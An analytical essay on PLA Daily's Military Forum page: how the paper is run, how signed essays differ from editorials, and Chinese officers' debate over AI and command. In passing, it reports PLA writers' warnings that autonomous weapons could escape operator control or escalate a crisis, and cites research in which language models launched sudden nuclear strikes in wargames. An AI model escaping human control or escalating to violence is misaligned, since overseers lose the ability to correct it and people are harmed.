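# PLA Daily's theory pages as a forum for Chinese military debate

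## The newspaper and its Military Forum page

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping chairs the CMC. Most of the paper covers military and Party news, but on its Military Forum (军事论坛) page, officers and military academics write under their own names about how armies will fight future wars. Analysts outside China read these essays closely because the PLA does not publish most of the regulations that govern its units. How much analysts can infer from an essay depends first on what kind of newspaper PLA Daily is.

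### Who runs the paper

The first issue of PLA Daily appeared on 1 January 1956. Since February 2018 the paper has belonged to the PLA News Communication Centre, under the CMC's Political Work Department, which handles Party affairs, ideology and personnel in the military. State Media Monitor, a research project on who controls news outlets, reports in its profile *People's Liberation Army Daily* that there is no outside check on the editors' superiors, such as an independent board, a charter of editorial autonomy or a regulator who could overrule the military. The staff are serving soldiers and civilian employees of the armed forces. They are promoted through the military personnel system and work under military secrecy rules as well as the controls that all Chinese journalists face.

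PLA Daily's core readers are the troops. The PLA requires subscriptions down to the squad, its smallest unit. Anyone can buy a copy for 0.80 yuan, and People's Daily Online reposts some of the theory essays. An author on the theory page is therefore writing for young soldiers, generals and foreign analysts at once, which must limit how specific the author can be about the PLA's own plans.

On 31 December 2025, the eve of the paper's seventieth anniversary, CMC vice chairman Zhang Shengmin read out a letter from Xi at a meeting in Beijing. Neither the state news agency's English account, Xinhua's *Xi congratulates PLA Daily on its 70th anniversary* (2025), nor State Media Monitor's summary of the letter includes any request for debate. According to Xinhua, Xi asked the paper to keep to its fundamental principles while innovating, and to build a more effective modern military communication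 system. State Media Monitor's blunter summary says the paper must remember that it belongs to the Party and serves the military, must be run by politically responsible leaders, and must keep to the correct line in guiding opinion.

Xi had made the same demand in person ten years earlier, when he visited the paper's offices on 25 December 2015. He insisted that the army's newspaper take "the Party" as its surname (军报姓党), according to a Xinhua report in Xinyang Daily (2015). The exhibits he saw included old issues with major articles from the 1978 debate over whether practice is the only test of truth. PLA Daily has therefore carried serious argument before, but on a question that divided the Party leadership.

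### Forms of war, theory and doctrine

PLA writers divide military history into "forms of war" (战争形态). In PLA Daily's Military Forum of 20 June 2019, Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi defined a form of war as a historical stage marked chiefly by the technology of its main weapons. A new form has arrived when equipment, the organization of forces and the way they fight have all changed fundamentally. They counted four so far. The first two are cold-weapon and firearm warfare, and the third is mechanized warfare, fought with tanks, ships and aircraft. According to the summary in Iida's *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, describes mechanized warfare as winning by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. The fourth is informatized warfare (信息化战争), in which information networks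 decide the outcome. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI and autonomous systems are decisive, comes next. Liu Jinjun wrote in the Military Forum of 21 July 2021 that mechanized war centres on the platform, meaning the individual tank or ship, informatized war on the network, and intelligentized war on data. The line between informatized and intelligentized war is not clear. Wang and his co-authors wrote in 2019 of a move towards the "advanced stage" of informatized war, with intelligentized features more and more visible, whereas the Taiwanese scholar Hsieh's *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (2020) presents intelligentized war as a fifth form in the PLA's reckoning. According to Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), the change could prove revolutionary or fall short of that, depending on how far AI develops.

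Military theory here means argument about how to fight and how to prepare for it. Formal doctrine consists of the regulations and operational outlines that bind PLA units, most of them unpublished. No unit has to act on an essay, and an officer is free to dispute its definitions, such as what Wang, Bai and Yuan mean by a form of war. The standard definitions for everyone are in the PLA's official dictionary of military terms, the *Junyu* (军语). In November 2026 the PLA was distributing a new edition for use throughout the force. Kang and Jia (2026), in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, report that more than 80 per cent of the content differs from the 2011 edition, and that "unmanned swarm saturation attack" is among the new entries.

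Hu Jian, who had worked on exercises for years, complained on the same 2019 page that some new operational theories went "out of shape" when troops tried them in training. In one brigade exercise, the Red side could find no way into the Blue side's mobile defence. Blue soldiers told him that Red could take out their command post and still lose, because units below battalion size did the real fighting and could coordinate among themselves. Hu concluded that striking the nodes of an enemy's system might work in a campaign but do little at brigade level. He also blamed PLA theorists for uncritically adopting foreign ideas that had developed alongside foreign equipment and organization. The PLA was then rebuilding its operational regulations, and Hu wanted some reflection first.

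### Military Forum in print

In the years around 2020, Military Forum came out mainly on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Tuesday issues include those of 11 February, 28 April and 8 December 2020 and 18 May 2021. Thursday issues include the 2019 page with Hu's complaint and those of 7 May and 4 June 2020, 18 March 2021 and 30 March 2023. Liu Jinjun's essay, however, ran on a Wednesday. Military Forum usually appeared on page 7. Five complete pages from 2019 to 2021 have four essays each.

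The header names a responsible editor. Hou Yongbo and Xu Sanfei alternated in this period, at times with Zhao Jingxuan listed second. Up to May 2021 the header usually also gave a public e-mail address, "militaryforum" at the commercial webmail service 163, which suggests that the editors accepted manuscripts from outside their circle. The address is missing from the headers of 21 July 2021 and 30 March 2023. Political commentary had its own page, August 1 Commentary (八一评论), which had a different editor, address and set of columns in PLA Daily's issue of 9 September 2019.

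Three column titles appear on all five complete pages: "Study Military Affairs, Study War, Study Fighting" (研究军事、研究战争、研究打仗), which labels the long articles; "Contending Views" (观点争鸣); and "Examining the Sword by Lamplight" (挑灯看剑), a phrase from a Song dynasty poem. The fourth title is "Talking of War" (谈兵论道) on the 2019 page and "Pooled Ideas" (群策集) on the other four. "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争面面观), another column title associated with the paper's theory essays, appears on none of the five. The format of "Contending Views" involves less debate than its title suggests. No author on these pages replies by name to another PLA writer, and Hu Jian's attack on weak theory is aimed at "some people".

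The page also covers subjects other than AI. On 8 December 2020 one writer warned commanders about anger with the story of Cao Jiu, a general of ancient China who was ordered to hold a city and stay inside it, but marched out to defeat after enemy troops taunted him. On 28 April 2020 the page ran a long article by Qi Jianguo on new guiding ideas for joint operations, alongside a piece on the ethics of intelligentized war and another on the need to start military theory from the right premise.

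The longest essay has a short unsigned note above or beside it, headed either "lead-in" (引言) or "reading note" (阅读提示), that summarizes the essay and stresses its importance. None of the notes on the five complete pages includes the disclaimer, common in Western journals, that the views are the author's own. Shorter essays often have a one-sentence extract above the text instead of a note.

The form was still in use in November 2026. On Tuesday 24 November, Military Forum ran an essay by Zhang and Meng (2026), *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, on how AI changes the way commanders understand a battle. The essay opens with a lead-in. One of the essay's claims is that commanders should stop looking for the single best plan and choose a satisfactory one based on the odds at the time. Earlier that month, the newspaper used a reading note to introduce PLA Daily's *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* (2026), on how forces can learn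 during a war, and a lead-in to introduce PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026), on putting military theory into practice.

Military Forum prints its authors' names without rank, post or institution, so a reader has to find out from other publications whether a given author helps to write regulations or teaches at a provincial academy. Hu Jian's remark about his work on exercises is a rare clue within an essay. The most likely affiliations are the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, whose experts also helped compile the new *Junyu*; the National Defense University, which trains senior officers; and ordinary units. The twenty essays on the five complete pages have 31 authors, and no name appears twice, which suggests a wide pool of contributors rather than a group of regular columnists.

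Readily available Chinese sources do not give the date Military Forum began or describe how its editors solicit essays, who reviews them, or what gets rejected. A reader therefore could not tell from a printed essay whether an editor chose it from the submissions or a department asked for it.

There is also no good figure for how much theory the paper publishes. According to State Media Monitor, PLA Daily reported publishing more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles in 2025 connected with Xi's thinking and the Party's political and military agenda, but that total does not separate the three kinds of article. If Military Forum kept up four essays twice a week all year, it would print a little over 400, equal to about a sixth of the total, and it is unclear whether a technical essay on, say, infantry would count towards the 2,600.

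### The page of 7 May 2020

The issue of Thursday 7 May 2020, with Xu Sanfei as responsible editor, is an ordinary example. Its long article, Liu Weiqi's "What design outlook should informatized warfare have?", appears under the "Study Military Affairs" label with a reading note. Liu discusses how to plan for future wars. He wants planners to start from what the state needs from a war and what new technology makes possible, and to use less detail the further ahead they plan. Plans for the near future should be detailed, aimed at a specific opponent, built on existing forces and regularly revised. Those for the middle distance can be rougher and assume weapons now in early research. For the far future, planners need only predict what kind of war is coming and steer technology towards it.

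Most of Liu's cases are foreign, such as Russia's campaign in Syria and the American "third offset" strategy, which made autonomy and AI the basis of a new military edge. His main Chinese example is the Korean War. He names some recent PLA concepts, including "light war" and "target-centric warfare", without explaining them. He ends by asking the theatre commands, which run the PLA's joint operations, to work out what they need from designs of this kind. The title uses "informatized" rather than "intelligentized", and Liu says little about AI, mentioning it by name only once, when he describes the American strategy.

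Li Jiyong writes that the new infantryman moves over any terrain, connects with joint forces and fights alongside robots. But he insists that close combat will always be a trait of the infantry. However many unmanned systems there are, he argues, a clash between two systems ends in a clash between people, so soldiers must be able to use the bayonet as well as launch missiles.

The most sceptical piece, by Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, is about wargames and computer simulation. They say that the PLA often uses these tools to predict results, and that the predictions are often far off. They attribute some of the error to bad data or a bad model, which planners can fix, and the rest to chance. The possible outcomes of a battle vary so widely that even the average of many runs may be far from what happens, and a better model would not change that. Hu and Wang would use wargames to find out how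 a problem works and to train the judgement of staff officers, with computers handling movement and fuel consumption while people make the command decisions. They also claim that the most famous successful wargames all came before the computer, citing Pearl Harbor, Midway and the Blitzkrieg, and that results have got worse since machines took over. Midway is an odd example, because the Japanese navy wargamed that operation and lost the battle.

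Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote the last of the four essays, on the dangers of military AI. They list five dangers, including an arms race that no great power dares to leave and the spread of AI weapons among terrorists. They call for controlling these risks but don't propose any particular rule.

These shorter pieces appear under the page's other three column titles, "Pooled Ideas", "Contending Views" and "Examining the Sword by Lamplight". None of the four essays refers to another, even though Liu praises American pre-war simulation while Hu and Wang doubt that simulation can predict anything. A reader cannot tell from the layout which view, if either, has support above the responsible editor.

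## Signed essays, editorials and commentator articles

PLA Daily also prints articles whose views clearly have support above the responsible editor. An editorial (社论) has no author's name and represents the views of the newspaper and, through it, the CMC. A commentator article (评论员文章) ranks lower and carries the byline "PLA Daily Commentator" instead of a person's name. Pseudonymous commentary appears under an invented name, which several writers may share. Military Forum essays are signed essays, published under the authors' real names, and the views are primarily the authors' own.

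| Type | Byline | Usual place | Purpose | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | None | Front page | To give the official position on a major event | The paper's and, through it, the CMC's |
| Commentator article | "PLA Daily Commentator" | News pages, often the front page | To explain a position and press it on the troops | The paper's |
| Pseudonymous commentary | An invented name | Varies | To argue a case, often against a foreign government | Not clearly the paper's, but more than one writer's |
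| Signed essay | Real names | Theory pages such as Military Forum | To propose, explain or dispute an idea | The authors' |

An article's byline is a better guide than its page number, because the same page can carry different sections. Military Forum usually appears on page 7, but on 4 June 2021 PLA Daily (2021) gave that page to Ideological Front (思想战线), a political theory page with its own editor and e-mail address.

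### Where the ladder comes from

The ranking comes from work on People's Daily, which speaks for the Party's Central Committee, rather than on PLA Daily. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) examines how Beijing warns other countries before it uses force, and ranks statements by leaders, official protests, and People's Daily commentary. An editorial outranks a commentator article, and the newspaper tends to use higher-ranking forms as a crisis gets worse. Its first authoritative comment on the border dispute with Vietnam came in September 1978. Editorials followed in November and December, and China attacked in February 1979. The ranking excludes signed articles because they do not speak for the regime as a whole.

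Bylines such as "observer" and "contributing commentator" rank between commentator articles and ordinary ones, and Godwin and Miller call them "quasi-authoritative". Their rank varies. Godwin and Miller's table puts "observer" below "commentator", but they describe an "observer" article of August 1999 as highly authoritative, and in the early 1960s People's Daily used "observer" articles where it would later use commentator articles.

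Godwin and Miller give PLA Daily only a few lines. They write that its editorials and commentator articles speak for the paper as an institution, as do those of other national dailies and the provincial Party papers. But the authority of such articles is "a step or more removed" from that of People's Daily, so they do not normally count among Beijing's warnings. Godwin and Miller establish nothing more about the paper's own articles. The ranking of article types within PLA Daily, and the place of pseudonymous articles in it, are inferences from People's Daily. So is the idea that PLA Daily speaks for the CMC as People's Daily speaks for the Central Committee, though the CMC's ownership of the paper makes this inference fairly safe. Godwin and Miller were also writing about foreign disputes and do not discuss essays on military theory.

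Godwin and Miller's examples give PLA Daily a slightly larger role than their rule does. On 18 August 1999, during a crisis over Taiwan, the paper ran a commentator article declaring that the PLA would rather lose a thousand men than an inch of territory. They include it in their account of the crisis, alongside a series of People's Daily articles. They also imagine a future dispute in the South China Sea, in which PLA Daily publishes a signed article about a naval exercise as the foreign ministry's spokesman raises the same subject. Even a signed article could form part of a warning there, but only because other officials were saying similar things at the same time, which is not the case for an essay on infantry or wargames.

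The menu at People's Daily Online lists several pseudonyms, including Ren Zhongping (任仲平) and Zhong Sheng (钟声), separately from editorials and commentator articles. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Zhong Sheng articles from 2025 that attacked American tariffs, one of which called them a "boomerang" that would hit the US economy. It calls these pieces "editorials", which overstates their rank by at least one level. PLA Daily has its own house pseudonyms, such as Jun Sheng (钧声), which sounds like the Chinese for "voice of the army". A reader can infer from such a pseudonym that the piece is more than one officer's opinion, but not who approved it.

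### The articles on Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli

An example of the highest-ranking format, the editorial, appeared in January 2026. At 3 p.m. on Saturday 24 January, the Ministry of National Defense briefly announced, without details, an investigation of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. *What’s Behind Xi Jinping’s Purges?* (Mansoori, 2026) recounts that Xinhua released a list of serious charges at 11 p.m. The text credits the list to Xinhua, but the notes identify the source as a PLA Daily editorial. *‘Zero tolerance’ in anti-graft war* (Jiang, 2026), a report for the state-run China Daily, also calls it an editorial. The editorial ran on PLA Daily's front page the next morning, without a byline.

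In the editorial, the paper accused the two generals of trampling on the system that gives the CMC chairman, Xi, final responsibility for the armed forces. It also told all troops to support the investigation. No newspaper editor in China could make that accusation against a CMC vice chairman on his own authority, so the editorial was in effect a statement by the leadership, and analysts treated it as one. Tang (2026), in *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge*, compared it almost word by word with the October 2025 editorial on the fall of He Weidong, another vice chairman. The paper had accused He of "undermining" the chairman's system, but said Zhang and Liu had also "trampled on" it. Tang concludes that the two had openly defied Xi. Reading this closely is reasonable for an editorial, where officials have presumably checked every phrase, but not worthwhile for a Military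 Forum essay, where the wording may reflect only the author's taste. Even for an editorial, a change of verb is weak evidence for why Xi removed two generals.

The articles that followed were of lower rank. Mansoori's notes give the byline of the 1 February article as "PLA Daily Commentator", and PLA Daily's *Firmly Investigating and Punishing Corrupt Officials* (2026), published on 2 February, has the same byline. In another article, on 31 January, the paper predicted that Zhang and Liu would end up "nailed to the pillar of shame in history". This may well have been a commentator article too, but Chinascope's *PLA Daily Commentary Casts Zhang Youxia as a Political Enemy*, which translates parts of it, leaves out the byline.

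Readers abroad often missed the difference. The Institute of Chinese Studies in New Delhi, which published a translation of the 2 February piece, introduced it as the paper's second "editorial/commentary" on the case and dated the first editorial to 1 February, a week late. According to NTU's *China's top general probe to 'remove obstacles' in military* (2026), the Singapore academic Dylan Loh told the news agency AFP that it was unusual for PLA Daily "editorials" to have discussed the two men more than once. The repetition may have been unusual, but these sources show only one editorial, followed by at least two commentator articles, so the paper was reinforcing a position it had already announced rather than issuing a new one each time.

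Officers also wrote about the purges under their own names. China Policy's *state media signals the PLA anti-corruption campaign will continue* summarizes a PLA Daily article by Ren Long of the National Defense University's Political College, who argued that "politics always comes first" and that corruption had not been fully rooted out. The heading attributes to "state media" a view that the text attributes to Ren. This mistake is easy to make because a signed article on such a subject can sound just like an editorial. Sang (2025), in *Stricter and higher than local standards leading the entire party*, wrote about He Weidong's case on page 2 of PLA Daily. Sang called the fight against corruption one that the army "cannot afford to lose" and ended with a call to win the "tough, protracted, and overall battle" against it. Both phrases appear in the January 2026 editorial, the second in its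 headline. Godwin and Miller warn of the same problem with Beijing's threats to other countries. Because the same stock phrases occur in low-level and high-level commentary, they say, analysts have to go by the authority of the source rather than the wording.

### "Tacit endorsement"

If only editorials and commentator articles state the paper's position, the standing of a Military Forum essay is unclear. Michael Dahm, an American analyst and retired naval intelligence officer, wrote in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that articles of this kind are "far from authoritative guidance" but come with the "tacit endorsement of the Chinese military establishment". He described debate within the PLA as robust and often contrarian, and told Western analysts to separate the leadership's guidance from dissent or consensus among the writers.

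The first half of the claim holds up well, since an essay binds no unit. The main complication is that an essay may contain guidance from elsewhere. A regulation quoted in an essay binds the troops, but it would bind them just as much if the essay had never appeared.

Dahm himself does not always keep to the distinction. In his next paragraph he refers to "authoritative commentaries" in official PLA media. Later he reports that Chinese analysts "are directed" to guard against treating weapons as people and people as weapons. He cites no such order, and the surrounding sentences are about what individual authors think, so this small slip presents an officer's advice as an instruction from above.

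"Tacit endorsement" is harder to judge. Publication shows that the subject is open for discussion and that the editors saw no breach of secrecy or political discipline in the essay. They must also have thought it worth the troops' time. The responsible editor, whose name is on the page, has good reason to avoid anything that would embarrass his military superiors. An essay arguing that the army should serve the state instead of the Party would not pass review.

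None of this shows that anyone above the editor agreed with the argument, or even read it. Nor does it show that the PLA is building the weapon or testing the method that an essay describes. The page of 7 May 2020 carried both Liu Weiqi's praise for American simulation and Hu and Wang's doubts about its predictions, which suggests that printing an essay did not mean endorsing it. The PLA permits its officers to argue about simulation, and the editors thought these arguments fit to print.

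How much this permission means depends on how many manuscripts the editors reject, and they do not publish that number. An essay's appearance means little if they print nearly every competent manuscript, but Dahm's "endorsement" is closer to the truth if they reject many for not fitting current policy. The meaning of publication also depends on the subject. On loyalty to the Party, where signed authors repeat the editorials' phrases, a reader can safely assume that the leadership agrees. That assumption fails on technical questions, which make up most of what Military Forum prints.

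### Three hard cases

Hu Shuai and Wei Gaojie published a short comment in PLA Daily on 28 October about soldiers who use the wrong forms of address. On visits to units they had often heard recruits call any veteran "squad leader", whether or not he held that post, and some soldiers call a superior's secretary "the chief secretary". The newsletter Pekingnology translated the piece, with both authors' names, under the headline *PLA Daily tells military to address one another formally*. The headline wrongly attributes the message to the paper, which only agreed to print it. The observations and the appeal to leaders to set an example are Hu and Wei's own, and the rule comes from the PLA's Internal Regulations, which they cite. The regulations already required soldiers to use an official title, a surname followed by the title, or the title followed by "comrade". A reader can therefore cite the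 regulations for the PLA's requirement of formal address, and the comment for two authors' view that many soldiers ignore it. Their list of five common mistakes rests on "a survey" about which they give no details.

An essay by a very senior officer, such as the one Lieutenant General He Lei published in August 2019, is harder to interpret. Godwin and Miller rank officers' statements by post and normally take what leaders say about foreign policy as the consensus of the leadership. Their list of such statements covers speeches, interviews and meetings with foreign guests, but not essays on theory. Without a printed rank, a reader of Military Forum also has to recognize the author's name. If the author has retired, the essay has his reputation behind it but no current post.

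Even a serving leader's article may be far from the official line. Zhang Youxia published an article about modernizing the armed forces in People's Daily on 12 November 2025, when he was still a CMC vice chairman; ten weeks later he was under investigation. Tang compared the article with the Party leadership's recommendations for the next five-year plan. Zhang treated networked information systems and unmanned, intelligent warfare as urgent, while the Party's list of tasks was longer and put more weight on "military struggle". In Tang's reading, Zhang also placed the goal of effective joint operations nearer to 2035 than to Xi's deadline of 2027.

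Tang wrote two days after the announcement, when it was easy to read signs of a quarrel into anything Zhang had published, and the differences may be only ones of emphasis. But if Tang is right, Zhang's article did not give the CMC's view, even though he sat directly below Xi on the commission. In either case, it is safest to treat the order of priorities as Zhang's own, and only the tasks that also appear in the Party's recommendations as official policy. The same caution applies to a general's essay in Military Forum, though there may be no published policy to compare it with.

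In the last case, Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* (2026) reports that People's Daily republished a PLA Daily article on how to win informatized and intelligentized wars. The article called for planners to shape future wars instead of reacting to them, and treated data, algorithms and networks as decisive in combat. Chinascope's link, dated 27 January 2026, leads to the military channel of People's Daily Online, the paper's website, which labels such reprints "Source: PLA Daily" (来源：解放军报). The reprint looks like a promotion because People's Daily is the only newspaper that speaks for the Central Committee, but a signed article would not speak for the Committee even in the printed paper.

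Reprinting an essay shows at most that the website's editors found it suitable for their readers. It is no further evidence of the CMC's views. Four days later the same channel reprinted the attack on Zhang and Liu, so it carries articles of very different standing. Chinascope names two newspapers but no authors, which makes the argument look more official than it was. It is safer to check who signed the PLA Daily original before quoting the essay.

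## What the essays disagree about

A set of essays amounts to a debate if the writers make claims that cannot all be right, reply to one another, and leave some questions open. The page of 7 May 2020 contains incompatible claims about simulation but no replies, though one page is limited evidence. Analysts who have read the essays in large numbers report one disagreement that has lasted for years, about how much of a war commanders can delegate to machines.

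### Surveys of the essays

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for the American research organization CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) analysed 52 Chinese newspaper articles. They searched for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in articles published between 18 October 2017, when Xi used the second term at a Party congress, and 1 December 2020. About 36 of the articles (69 per cent) came from PLA Daily, and the rest came from five other newspapers. Writers from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter of the 52.

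Most authors wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, while a minority expected that machines would eventually replace them. Few defined intelligentized warfare, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no agreed definition. One definition they quote covers the use of AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence", which is consistent with both views. They concluded that the PLA had no official understanding yet of what such a war would be like, and that it would probably need one before it could write doctrine.

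The essays also disagreed on smaller points. Some authors expected huge swarms of cheap drones to exhaust an enemy's defences, while others thought AI would let smaller units do the work of large ones. Several argued that cheap robots would make war more likely because fighting would take fewer lives and less money. A few disagreed, comparing the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons.

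A keyword search is biased because an officer who thinks AI is overrated may never use either search term. Iida found nobody arguing that AI would have only a minor effect on military affairs, but he too was reading work by people who had chosen to write about AI.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. There were about 370, which is the best available figure for how much theory the newspaper prints in a year. Of these, 132, or just over a third, dealt with intelligentization. Takagi counted 40 articles on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations to influence what people think and feel, and 10 on situational awareness (a commander's picture of the battlefield). Others covered training, logistics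 and weapons development.

Many writers warned that an unmanned weapon might escape its operator's control, or malfunction because of bias in its training data. They also warned that machines might strike first by mistake, or fight so fast that a crisis escalated before political leaders could act. Some thought AI would make violent conflict more frequent and lead to breaches of the laws of war. Some objected that language models such as ChatGPT, which predict the next word, can give only random answers on military matters outside their training data, and that an enemy could poison the data. Others pointed out that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, but intercepted signals and reconnaissance reports arrive unlabelled and mixed with enemy deception.

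Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits. Signed essays can't quite support that, since they show what some authors think and what the editors let them print. Takagi also mentions American experts who suggested that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses, and the essays are evidence against that. He doesn't say how many of the 132 articles raised the risks.

The human role is less prominent in a wider set of publications. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organization RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. They single out integration, which means linking sensors, data and weapons so that the PLA can find and strike a target faster. They say that many PLA decision-makers are "starting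 to recognize" that integration will be difficult and could create new weaknesses. If so, the essayists recognized such problems earlier, since the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected were already describing AI's dependence on electricity, networks and clean data before 2021.

### Whether people remain decisive

Writers who stressed people over technology made several arguments. In PLA Daily in June 2020, Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao argued that technology can defeat an enemy only through human initiative. They called human control of AI the core of intelligentized operations and a requirement of the ethics of war. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces wrote on 30 April 2019 that machines could not surpass human creativity and flexibility, and that people would remain central to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. (Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite a 1998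 book chapter on Chinese migrants for a similar point, but this is evidently a footnote error, and they probably mean this essay.) Others argued that war is a conflict between people, so winning means influencing a human enemy.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite four PLA Daily essays from 2019 for the opposing view. Li Minghai, of the National Defense University, recalled the 2016 win by Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol and predicted that neural networks would take people "out of the loop". Chai Shan thought AI would run the decision cycle so fast that it would replace people. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expected advanced AI to coordinate operations and set the pace of battle on its own. Lieutenant General He Lei made a weaker claim, that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could be replaced, which leaves open where that is possible.

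The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's footnotes also cite Li and Chai for the claim that machines cannot match human creativity, and He for the claim that AI will still need people to design and manage it. Only Chen and Cong appear on just one side. In Iida's summary, Li holds both views. For now, he leaves decisions that call for some artistry to people and data processing to machines. If neural networks keep improving, he expects them to make strategic decisions without human involvement. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far and how fast AI will develop.

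Iida gives the same explanation for the disagreement over whether intelligentized war is a new form of war. On 9 March 2018 Ren Zehua and Jing Bing called it the highest form of informatized war, whereas on 26 July Li Shijiang and two co-authors predicted a new military revolution on the scale of gunpowder or steam.

The essays disagree more sharply about what commanders should delegate now. On 18 April 2019 Yuan Yun and two co-authors, from the Academy of Military Sciences, divided command into three levels. At the tactical level, they would let AI command air, missile and network defence because human reactions are too slow, with exceptions for politically sensitive actions, special objectives and complex environments. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the planning and choice of targets. At the strategic level, people would decide when to start and stop fighting and would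 control any weapon that could cause mass casualties. By contrast, an October 2019 essay in the Party journal Qiushi insisted that commanders "at all levels" must make the decisions and issue combat orders in person. That requirement would rule out letting AI command air defence, as Yuan and the co-authors proposed.

Yuan's essay is also the nearest thing to a reply in either survey. Its title begins with "also discussing" (也谈), which Chinese authors often use to join someone else's argument. The next words, "autonomous decision making", are in quotation marks, as if taken from another author. Neither Iida nor the title identifies that author.

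Two essays from January 2020 are halves of one argument rather than another exchange, because Xu Chunlei and Yang Wenzhe co-wrote both. On 14 January, Fu Wanjuan, Yang and Xu asked what stays the same in intelligentized warfare. A week later, Xu, Yang and Hu Jianwen asked what changes.

According to the first essay, people remain decisive, setting the goals and shaping the software and data while AI carries out their orders. According to the second, the way commanders decide will change. Computers have so far been tools outside the human brain, but in future a "command brain" will join the two, and people and machines will decide together. The essays are only loosely consistent, because a machine that shares in a decision does more than carry out orders. Iida found that other authors used three Chinese terms for this kind of cooperation, and took the lack of a settled name as a sign that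 the question was still open.

Writers also disagreed in 2023 about whether AI would surpass human commanders. Some of those Takagi surveyed wrote that people would remain supreme on the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Others expected AI to outdo most commanders, citing AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned by playing against itself without studying human games. They argued that if war is similar, AI could prepare for future wars without learning from past ones. But Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, and the essays on enemy deception and bad data explain why neither condition holds on a battlefield.

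Scholars at the Academy of Military Sciences and the Nanjing Political Academy wrote in PLA Daily on 4 December 2025 that decision-making was "even evolving toward" a model with people outside the loop. Hope's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* cites the essay as one of the more detailed on how the PLA wants to turn new technology into combat power. The scholars were describing a trend, and may still want commanders to have the final say.

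PLA Daily often says that human commanders should have the last word on operations involving AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly took this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, an increase of about 3.4 times. Over the same period, articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those that linked AI to command roughly tripled. Relative to the number of articles about AI in command, the assurance therefore became only slightly more common.

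Lim counts phrases across the whole newspaper without interpreting each article, and takes the result as the institution's position on the grounds that nothing appears in PLA Daily without authorization. That is reasonable for a message the paper has printed hundreds of times without revising it. But it does not show that every author who departs from the message has official backing, or that those who repeat it believe it.

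Authors also have a political reason to favour people over machines. Mao taught that people, not weapons, decide wars, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found some authors invoking Marxist and Maoist teaching directly. An officer takes no risk by writing that people remain decisive, while one who expects machines to take over has to explain why this does not contradict Mao. The majority in the surveys is therefore weak evidence of what most officers think. The newspaper's usual argument is that only a human being can bear responsibility for war. Lim calls this argument "strikingly professional rather than political", but it also protects a political principle, since the Party commands the army through its officers.

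### "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"

Military Forum's long article on 21 January 2025, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu 2025), was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. It ran in the column "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare". Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belong to the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, the sort of tool whose predictions Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang distrusted. After the first mention, Rong and Hu use the English abbreviation throughout, which makes their subject clear because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

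Rong and Hu write that "many" think large models only improve existing weapons. They argue that AGI is different because it would speed up science itself. They then ask whether it would make war disappear. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars come from misjudging the other side's strength or will, so better intelligence might prevent them. Rong and Hu reply that not every war begins with a miscalculation, that AGI is unpredictable and opaque, and that it might make leaders overconfident. If it favours the attacker, the best defence becomes striking first, which makes war more likely.

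Their discussion of deterrence is mainly about whether AGI should have the authority to fire. They write that AGI is a much weaker deterrent without that authority, but that granting it would make human lives depend on a machine with no stake in them. They cite research in which language models launched sudden nuclear attacks in a wargame, even from a neutral posture. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They ask whether people could control a powerful AGI at all, but leave the question for "deep reflection".

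Later they write that AI must remain under human control and that its values must match those of people. They don't explain how a weaker intelligence could ensure either, so Hinton's objection still stands. They are firmer about the nature of war. They argue that even a war between machines would serve to force an enemy to submit, and that its essence would still lie in "human nature", which they think AI can hardly reproduce.

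Besides the usual introductory note, the editors added an afterword signed by Ye Chaoyang. Ye quotes the futurist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Ye adds that in AI development, people who believe they have covered 90 per cent of the distance look back and find they have barely passed 10 per cent. Ye takes no side on Rong and Hu's questions and ends with two more, about where AGI and intelligentized warfare are heading.

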